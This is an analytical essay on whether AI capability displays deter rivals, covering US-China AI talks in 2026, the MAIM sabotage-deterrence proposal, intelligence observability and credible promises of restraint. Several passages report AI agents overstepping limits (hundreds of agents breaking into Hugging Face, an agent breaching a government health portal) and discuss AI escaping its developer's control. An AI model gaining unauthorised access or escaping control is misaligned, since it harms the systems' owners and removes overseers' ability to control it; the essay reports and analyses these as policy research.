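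Some Chinese organisations reportedly began responding much earlier. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), by June security companies and state universities were building AI agents and training specialists to counter attacks by models such as Mythos. The site cites no primary source, so this is weak evidence. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August is much firmer evidence that Chinese development continued. Z.ai had been improving its models before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos Preview, and would probably have trained GLM-5.3 anyway.

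The effect of GPT-6 Astra is harder to assess because OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, less than two weeks before the report of Chen's article and three weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Chen may have finished writing before the launch, so his choice of two older models does not show that Astra had no effect on Beijing. Any change in Chinese behaviour later that month could have been a reaction to Mythos, Astra or neither.

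Bloomberg's sources said Beijing was planning no immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers, though it was preparing sanctions and trade restrictions in case Washington acted first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions on developers that stole intellectual property, after Moonshot released a model said to rival some of the best American ones. China's commerce ministry had promised "all necessary measures" in reply. Both governments were trying to deter each other with threats of economic punishment. The sources also said China wanted to keep relations warm before Xi's visit, which explains its restraint without assuming that it feared Mythos.

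### How laboratories react to each other's releases

Executives sometimes say that a rival's model has made them hurry. After R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. In December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, he declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later.

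As with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the gap was too short for OpenAI to have developed its model in response, so Google's display could have changed little beyond the release date. The memo also delayed OpenAI's work on advertising and some other products, so Google did slow the parts of its competitor's business that mattered least to the race between their best models.

Hurrying a release can leave less time for safety tests. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on how such speed affects relations between states. Miles Brundage argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which governments do not know what their rivals can do. She thinks a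 faster and more open race could give them a shared understanding of the risks.

Mythos Preview partly supports both Kreps and Brundage. It made one American laboratory's capabilities clearer to people in China, as Kreps would hope. But the officials in Bloomberg's report were worried about how the United States would use the model, and better information about its abilities could not resolve that worry. If Brundage is right, companies will cut corners, which is hard for outsiders to see. They can tell from a short gap between two releases that a company moved quickly, but not which tests it skipped.

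In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It revised the policy in February 2026 so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had adopted a related provision in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

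Suppose a laboratory needs three months to develop a missing safeguard. If it is six months ahead of a rival, it can pause and still be three months ahead. If it is only two months ahead, pausing would leave it one month behind. So if the rival convinces the laboratory that its lead is two months rather than six, the laboratory will no longer be willing to pause. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a display by a follower that has nearly caught up therefore discourages restraint, and a follower that wanted the leader to stop would do better to appear further behind.

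The rule could also encourage caution when a lead is large and obvious. But leads are rarely obvious, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so a company under commercial pressure can easily conclude that its lead is too small to allow a pause.

Governments do not always treat a lead as a reason for caution. In May 2026, the White House postponed an order on voluntary reviews of powerful AI models (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Trump said that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asked some companies to submit models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. In late July he argued against tight restrictions for the opposite reason, saying they could put the United States second to China. If being ahead and the risk of falling behind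 both count as arguments against restrictions, evidence about who is ahead will do little to bring restrictions about.

OpenAI did pause some training in August and September 2026, but after misconduct by its own agents rather than a display by a competitor.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The dialogue looks like the best candidate for restraint between states, and several events in the preceding months could explain it.

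| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and plan new bodies for trade and investment |
| July | Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models break into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| By 21 September | American and Chinese teams discuss AI during trade consultations |
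| 25 September | The White House announces the dialogue and the incident channel |
| 16 November | The United States restricts remote access to advanced chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" on AI |

The AI models of 2026 may have revived talks between the United States and China, but the two countries had discussed AI before. Their officials held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, almost two years before Mythos Preview, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) incorrectly calls the September talks the two countries' first AI dialogue.

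The topics officials said they discussed were mostly accidents and attackers outside either government. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had talked about uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that this could happen, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

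On this account, displaying a capability still matters, but it works differently from a threat. Seeing what models such as Mythos can do has made governments worry more about criminals using AI. If Washington and Beijing both fear the same criminals, each has a reason to talk even if neither fears the other.

The talks were also part of economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Bessent was closely involved in preparing the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) describes a wider package that included better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and continued work on American concerns about supplies of rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. An AI dialogue may be an attractive part of such a package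 because it requires few concessions. The White House set no date for opening the channel and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

Trade probably explains when and where the officials met, and concern about accidents explains most of what they agreed to discuss. The influence of American capability is the hardest to judge. A government that joined the talks because it felt weak would gain nothing by admitting it, and could cite the need for a channel to report accidents instead. The public agenda is therefore weaker evidence that fear of American capability didn't matter than it is that accidents did.

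Trump did not present the September agreement as a step towards restraint. On the day of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). A week after the announcement, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he was rejecting calls for closer cooperation.

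Bessent was more positive in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, closing a way for Chinese companies to use hardware they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

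The meeting in Shenzhen went further than the one in Washington, at least in words. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI risks together and keep AI under human control. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent says the leaders agreed that AI should not launch major military operations unless a human is involved. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

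Even an army that promised in writing to keep humans involved in decisions could still build the fastest system it could. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds is involved in the decision, but perhaps not in a way that would prevent a mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military had sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments set clear limits.

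### Could the displays have encouraged caution?

There is a reasonable case that AI demonstrations have encouraged restraint, starting with Mythos Preview. Chinese observers believed in the model's abilities although few could examine it, and senior officials worried about an attack. Beijing did not retaliate against Anthropic, and it wanted a "win-win" approach to the AI talks. Both governments then agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Trump wanted to leave AI alone in September but announced joint guardrails in November, and the two leaders reportedly accepted a limit on military use. Kreps had suggested a year earlier that a clearer view of what AI can do might help rivals form common expectations. On this reading, the demonstrations made both governments more careful about how they would use AI, even if neither stopped developing it.

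This is plausible, and such restraint would be more realistic than China abandoning the technology. States with nuclear weapons have often agreed on hotlines while continuing to build missiles. The timing also fits, since the new agreements followed the displays of April and September.

But deterrence does not explain the American response well. A display should mainly restrain the rival that sees it, yet the clearest public change came from Trump, whose country had produced both models. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he announced the guardrails amid growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Those outages could have changed his mind without any display by China. He had also given no details of the guardrails, and at the Shenzhen summit he still opposed any global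 regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

There is little sign that Beijing gave up any plan. Xi had urged human control of AI before the Shenzhen meeting, and a government that believes it is behind would ordinarily want the country ahead to accept limits. China also kept developing models and its own chips. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence, as they tried to build their own, though he thought they were many years behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has argued that the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A rival that believes this has little reason to give up the race, however impressive the leading country's latest model is.

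The displays may also have made the United States, as the leader, less willing to compromise. Bessent described the American technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China's foreign ministry publicly objected when the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A company that shows a powerful model and also wants its government to hold China back will struggle to convince Beijing that the model is no threat.

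How much these cases can show depends on whether restraint would have been visible. Suppose there is initially a 30 per cent chance that a display restrained a rival. Finding no public trace of restraint lowers that chance to about 4 per cent if restraint would leave a trace nine times out of ten, but only to about 28 per cent if it would leave one just one time in ten.

Commercial model development is close to the first case. Companies announce their models because they need customers, and Chinese laboratories kept announcing better ones after AlphaGo and after Mythos Preview. This is direct evidence that the displays did not stop them. A display may still have delayed or weakened a particular project, but this is hard to rule out because laboratories seldom explain why they cancel a training run.

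It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a demonstration has deterred a secret operation. If the Chinese government had planned to break into an American power grid in May 2026, then dropped the plan because American companies with Mythos would find the intruders too quickly, outsiders would have seen nothing, just as they would if no such plan had existed. Historians learned what the Soviet squadron had intended in 1973 from memoirs and a diary that became available decades later, and any corresponding records for Mythos Preview are less than a year old.

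## Can states deter each other's AI projects by showing that they could sabotage them?

Chinese laboratories kept improving their models after AlphaGo and after Claude Mythos Preview, so showing a rival an impressive AI system has not stopped the rival's work. A government that wanted to stop that work could threaten to sabotage it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that the major powers would come to deter one another with such threats. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

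The argument is about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A state with sole control of such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everyone. Rivals would feel threatened by either outcome, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would not try to build superintelligence alone.

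Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A state that started one could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. They describe a gradual response. A rival might begin with spying, then use cyberattacks or covert sabotage to spoil a training run. If that failed, it could physically damage data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear weapons to the list, and thinks China is much less likely to use the more severe options.

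Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls, in when a state acts. In the Cold War, each side could own nuclear weapons and expected retaliation only if it used them. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has the dangerous technology. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this.

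In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think AI sabotage lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible preparations, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: that the means of retaliation survive, that retaliation succeeds and that nobody loses control of the weapons.

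### Proving a threat that the rival could repair

Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out the proposal for general readers, calls on the United States to make clear its threat against destabilising projects. A rival would learn from a clear threat what Washington objects to, but a state with no way into the rival's computers could make the same threat. To prove its ability, a state might have to break into one of the rival's systems, and the rival would then look for the opening it used.

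Suppose, as an illustration, that racing to superintelligence costs a state 20 and brings it 100 if it succeeds, while a slower and less alarming programme is worth 30. If the state thinks there is a chance s that sabotage will stop the race, racing is worth

(1 − s) × 100 − 20.

At first the state puts s at 0.3, so racing is worth 50 and the state races. A rival then wrecks one of the state's smaller training runs. The state raises s to 0.7, which makes racing worth only 10, and the slower programme looks better. A few weeks later, the state's engineers find and close the opening the rival used. The state lowers s to 0.4, which makes racing worth 40, and goes back to racing.

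Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then writing for RAND, raised a further problem in an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that defies the threat loses only its programme if the sabotage works, and it would lose that anyway by obeying. In the illustration, a state whose only alternative is to stop, for a payoff of 0, will race unless s is above 0.8. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even if the threat stops no one, it can still be useful by pushing a state towards safer methods. The illustration partly supports this, because s needs to be above only 0.5 when the slower programme is available. But the state must also believe that its rival would not sabotage the slower programme.

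Some kinds of sabotage need much less proof than a break-in.

| Threat | How much proof it needs | How the target could respond | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack through a software flaw | A great deal | Repair the flaw, perhaps within days | Whether the attack still works |
| Cutting off AI hardware | Little | Stockpile chips, build its own factories over years | Whether the shortage would come soon enough |
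| Missile strike on data centres | Little | Disperse, shield and rebuild them | Whether the attacker would dare |

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise threats of damage that would be hard to repair. Advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that a developer cannot easily put them underground. They think powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state that has long-range missiles does not need to prove that it could hit one of these buildings.

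A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to prove that it would carry out the threat. Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, whereas China and the United States could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A rival will therefore often believe that a state could carry out an attack such as bombing but doubt that it would. It can more easily believe that the state would launch a cyberattack, but may doubt that the attack would work.

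A strike might also achieve too little. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. But Delaney also argues that computing power is still highly concentrated, and that even a successful defence would take time and money, giving a competitor a chance to catch up.

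An unproven threat might sometimes work better than a proven one. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. If American engineers could not rule this out, their government might hesitate to use the model for military work. It might not want to risk fighting a war on the assumption that the claim was false, even though the usual standard for signals is to ignore claims that take so little effort to make. But the threat would mostly make a finished model less useful, and would do less to deter anyone from building it.

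Supporters of MAIM would solve the repair problem by asking states to limit their repairs. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's suggestions for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race include placing data centres in remote areas, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missile defences is a partial precedent. However, missile defences have few other uses, whereas an AI laboratory also needs strong security to keep out criminals and prevent rivals from stealing the model.

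### What a rival can see of an AI project

A state that threatens to sabotage dangerous projects must be able to recognise them. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways this could fail. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, allowing China to reach superintelligence without interference.

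Arnold traces these errors to four problems. The core one is **poor proxies** for progress, and he thinks the other three follow from it. Outsiders can count chips and data centres fairly well, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, which they cannot photograph. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, partly because its developers had needed less hardware than Americans expected. The officials learned of DeepSeek's progress when the company released the model, and US intelligence agencies had apparently not told them beforehand.

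**Speed** leaves less time to correct a mistake. If a laboratory made a breakthrough and used it within days, a rival's spies might report it too late for the rival to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, takes months or years to produce superintelligence. That would leave time for sabotage if the rival noticed the recursion starting. It might not, because the same chips can run a chatbot for customers or a fleet of AI researchers, and a recursion could begin with people gradually checking less of the work.

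**Dispersed development** gives spies more places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on advanced models, with more in allied countries. He thinks China currently has the easier task because security at Western laboratories is poor. American agencies can study the open-weight models that Chinese companies release, but would find it harder to infiltrate the companies themselves.

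Espionage meant to prevent a conflict can also start one. A spy who learns how advanced a laboratory's work is may learn its methods too, and the laboratory's government cannot tell whether the rival wanted reassurance about the laboratory's progress or wanted to copy its methods. Each side therefore has reasons to tighten secrecy. A state that fears sabotage may spread false information to make its progress look slower.

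Unlike the Soviet air force in 1955, which wanted its bombers to look more numerous, an AI project under threat of sabotage has an incentive to look weak, which is unusual among the cases so far. Its rivals would therefore have reason to distrust modest test results, even honest ones. Test results can be very uncertain even when the developer cooperates, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

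Alarms about rare events are less reliable than they seem. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. An intelligence agency raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time when the rival is close, and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. The chance of a correct alarm that year is then 4 per cent and the chance of a false one is 9.5 per cent, so about 70 per cent of alarms are false. A government that waited for better evidence would make fewer false accusations, but it would miss more real threats than the one in five its agency already misses.

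### RAND's objections and the reply

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr concluded that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would watch the other's research with growing suspicion, and neither would know when the critical moment had come. They also thought a state might reach superintelligence before the sabotage arrived and then use it to block the attack. If so, the threat would give the state a reason to hurry. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds that the proposal does not yet meet the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat.

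Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but say that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think rules would reduce the dangers. States could explain which activities alarm them, begin with mild sabotage and gradually agree on inspections. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has shut down the American power grid.

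The reply is convincing about the source of the danger. If China believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the idea. But a government that has publicly promised to act also has its reputation at stake, and may find it harder to ignore an uncertain warning. The power grid example is weaker. When an attack doesn't happen, the reason may be that nobody wanted to make it. Training a model is also an ordinary commercial activity, unlike bringing down a grid, which is plainly hostile.

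Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who would carry it out. That may be true of the general risk, but it is in some tension with their proposal for using early, limited sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line. If the state blames faulty equipment, it receives no warning, and if it suspects sabotage but cannot identify the saboteur, it doesn't know whose line it crossed. A government that admits responsibility makes the warning clear but invites retaliation.

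The timing of the threat would also matter. Telling a state not to begin a recursion is deterrence. Once AI systems do much of a laboratory's research, making the laboratory stop is compellence, which is harder because its government has to publicly give up something it already has. If automation arrives in small steps, a rival may wait for an obvious violation until only compellence is possible.

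### When a lead provokes an attack

A demonstration that convinces a rival that it is falling behind could persuade it to attack. Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival used AI to dominate it, and 40 from the consequences of successfully attacking the rival's project. It does better to attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40 per cent. A demonstration that raises its estimate from 20 to 50 per cent would therefore make attacking the better choice. If the attack might fail, the threshold would be higher, because the government could suffer both losses.

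Arnold describes how this fear can reinforce itself. One government expects to be attacked if it looks close to superintelligence, so it considers attacking its rival first. The rival understands this and considers attacking first too. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders in AI or stealing their models.

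A state that expects to catch up has less to fear from a rival's lead. Delaney thinks China may rely on following quickly or on stealing American models, so that no gap becomes large enough to justify an attack. He also observes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. A rival's ability to match a display can therefore make the display less likely to provoke an attack, but also less likely to discourage the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a recursion could make a short delay decisive, so a state that was comfortable being four months behind might suddenly stop being comfortable.

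Delaney has estimated probabilities for the main steps. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would set American development back at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work roughly as proposed. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance of the most dangerous combination, in which China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgements, and he counts cyberattacks as sabotage, so even that combination need not mean war.

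Mazarr is much less worried about a sudden attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. He also expects discoveries to take years to turn into weapons or factories. He thinks American leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. He concedes that leaders who came to believe in a sharp threshold might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

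A bleaker view, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, is that if the winner takes everything, both governments will rush out systems they know are unsafe, because each fears defeat more than an accident. On this view, they are more likely to rush than to attack each other. The argument depends on the prize being as large as both governments imagine, and in particular on whether a state with nuclear weapons could lose everything to one with better AI.

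### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

A country that could still destroy its rival's cities would be very hard to conquer, however far behind it was in AI. Suppose that secure nuclear forces cut the country's loss in the last illustration from 100 to 60. Attacking at a cost of 40 would then make sense only if it thought the loss more than 67 per cent likely, so the demonstration that raised its estimate to 50 per cent would no longer provoke it to attack.

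The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that these forces may not stay secure. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth of today's. The leading state could then quickly build what it needed to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, and the rival, with weaker AI, could not build countermeasures fast enough. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that new missile defences, drones and cyberweapons could have a similar effect. The Cold War gives this worry some support, since the United States tracked Soviet submarines more successfully than most outside analysts knew.

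James Fearon sets out the main technical doubts in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. The defender could also add decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, however intelligent the software.

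Destroying every weapon in a large nuclear arsenal is hard, even with a very high chance of destroying each one. If the target state has 200 separate nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each weapon, there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

The calculation treats each weapon separately, but a cyberattack on the command system could use one flaw to stop many launches at once. Fearon's answer is to disconnect such systems from outside networks much more strictly. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. An attacker would also have to worry that someone had broken into its own computers.

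He thinks perfect missile defence would be no easier. If a defender improved its interceptors, its opponent would deploy more missiles, decoys and weapons that change course unpredictably, and could turn to other means of delivery. Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence.

Fearon and the Foundation for American Innovation disagree most about whether the threatened state can adapt in time. Fearon expects that it will, and thinks that turning a clever design into a working military force will still require factories, training and thousands of decisions that AI cannot settle. The foundation expects cheap, fast production to happen faster than the state can adapt. Neither can test a prediction about the 2030s, but the attacker has the harder task, since it must succeed almost completely on its first attempt.

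Given this evidence, Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that what leaders believe matters as much as what the technology can do. A government that wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless might attack an AI project to save them. Surviving missiles also don't protect against the other danger Hendrycks and his colleagues describe, an AI that escapes its developer's control, because such an AI may have no cities to threaten.

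David Frelinger and Mueller later proposed a very different plan from MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), they recommend making American AI development resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr similarly recommends defending data centres better and spreading them more widely, along with American and Chinese promises not to strike each other's projects. States are less tempted to attack a project that would survive, just as they are less tempted to attack a missile force that would survive.

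Hendrycks and Khoja would see some of the same construction as a warning sign. In their view, a state that shields its project after intermediate sabotage and refuses to negotiate has confirmed its hostile intentions. They want each side to remain able to stop the other, while the RAND researchers want neither side to gain by trying. The RAND approach seems safer once the protection is in place, at least against deliberate attack. Building that protection may be dangerous, because a rival that already fears the project will know that it is losing its chance to stop the work.

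## Can a laboratory or state show that its AI is under control, and would a rival hold back?

A threat to sabotage a dangerous AI project restrains a rival only if the rival also believes it will be safe if it stops. Schelling thought every threat needs this kind of assurance. The forum essay *Towards mutually assured cooperation* points out that, with AI, the rival needs assurance both that the leading state won't coerce it and that the leading state won't lose control of its own AI.

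The leading state could answer these fears by saying that its system does what the state intends and that the state will not use it to destroy its rival. Evidence for one claim does not support the other, and can even make the other harder to believe.

### When proof of control alarms a rival

In the earlier illustration of preventive attack, a rival would lose 100 if the leading state used AI to dominate it, and 40 if it attacked the project. Suppose it would also lose 100 if the AI escaped control. The rival puts the chance of escape at 20 per cent and the chance of domination at 10 per cent, so it expects to lose 30 by waiting rather than 40 by attacking, and it does not attack.

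The leading state then proves that its AI reliably follows instructions. The rival lowers its estimate of the chance of escape to 2 per cent. But an obedient AI is also a more dependable weapon, so the rival raises its estimate of the chance of domination to 40 per cent. Waiting now has an expected loss of 42, and the rival does better to attack. An ally of the leading state would probably find the same proof reassuring, because it fears an accident more than it fears the leading state's intentions.

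Proving control and proving restraint can also require opposite kinds of engineering. A developer trying to prove control will want to show that it can correct and retrain its AI, whereas a state trying to prove restraint will want to show that nobody, including the state itself, can retrain the AI for conquest. Patell and Guest note that researchers often consider the ability to change an AI's goals necessary for preventing accidents. A guarantee of restraint that carried over into every later generation of AI would probably have to suppress that ability.

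### What a promise of restraint has to cost

Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other countries' survival. To show that it would not do this, the United States could send costly signals or offer *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. Two problems affect all their proposals. The *power shift problem* is that penalties that restrain a state today may matter little to it once AI has made it far stronger. The *type shift problem* is that a state's intentions may change, because new leaders take over or power changes the old ones.

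Their model of a promise shows where credibility fails. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It promises not to trample the rival, and it will lose m if it breaks that promise. The rival then decides whether to attack, in which case each side loses c. If the rival waits, the leading state gains its advantage and decides whether to trample the rival. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive state gets V_D minus m from trampling, while a restrained state only loses m. If the leading state keeps its promise, both sides get 0.

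Suppose, for illustration, that V_D is 80, c is 40 and V_B is 100. If m is 30, an aggressive state gains 50 by breaking its promise, so it will do so. The rival then learns nothing from the promise, because either kind of state would make it, and the rival attacks if it thinks the leading state is more than 40 per cent likely to be aggressive. If m is 90, an aggressive state would lose 10 by breaking its promise, so it keeps it, and the rival can hold back without learning which kind of state it faces. In general, the promise works if V_D is no greater than m.

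Such a promise restrains an aggressive state but does not reveal whether a state is aggressive. Patell and Guest find only one exception, when an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. Money spent in advance does neither, because the aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an attack, as with the sunk costs discussed earlier. With these numbers, it would pay up to 120, while a restrained state would pay at most 40.

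The power shift problem reduces m. A penalty that costs a state 90 in lost trade and reputation today might cost it only 20 once it no longer needs trading partners, and it would then gain 60 by breaking its promise. American voters also might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, because a country with powerful AI could also do very well by outgrowing its rivals while keeping its good reputation. They doubt that the remaining penalty would be enough by itself.

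The model represents the type shift problem by adding a chance p that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival expects to lose p × V_B by waiting, so it holds back only if p is at most c/V_B, which is 0.4 here. This result assumes that a state that turns aggressive will trample, which does not follow from the rest of the model. With m at 90, even an aggressive state keeps its promise. New leaders would break it only if they valued domination at more than 90, or if the state's new power had reduced the penalty. A change of intentions is therefore most dangerous when it comes with a shift in power.

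All this assumes the rival is sure the advantage is coming, but real governments are much less certain. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 90 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to trample the rival. Multiplied together, these give about a 49 per cent chance of being trampled, which is above the 40 per cent at which the rival attacks. Measures that lowered only the last estimate, from 60 to 45 per cent, would reduce the overall chance to about 36 per cent, and the rival would wait.

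Patell and Guest suggest several such measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that define how an AI should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could claim a larger say over first strikes. None of these would be convincing alone, and some could backfire. For example, a new rule for weapons designed with AI might persuade a rival that such weapons are on the way. Still, the rival may need reassurance only for the few years it expects to take to catch up.

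### Giving up the means

A state could also hand over something valuable that it would lose if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Computing power should stay valuable in a world that runs on AI, which makes it better collateral than money. A state with overwhelming military power might take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at about the same time.

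The United States might go further and offer foreclosure guarantees, building AI that lacked the most threatening abilities or that refused to use them even on its own government's orders. A rival would have to verify that every American system it knew about had these limits, and that there were no secret systems without them. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, so the rival would need to keep checking. An AI limited to peaceful research might also invent something that an army could use without the AI's help.

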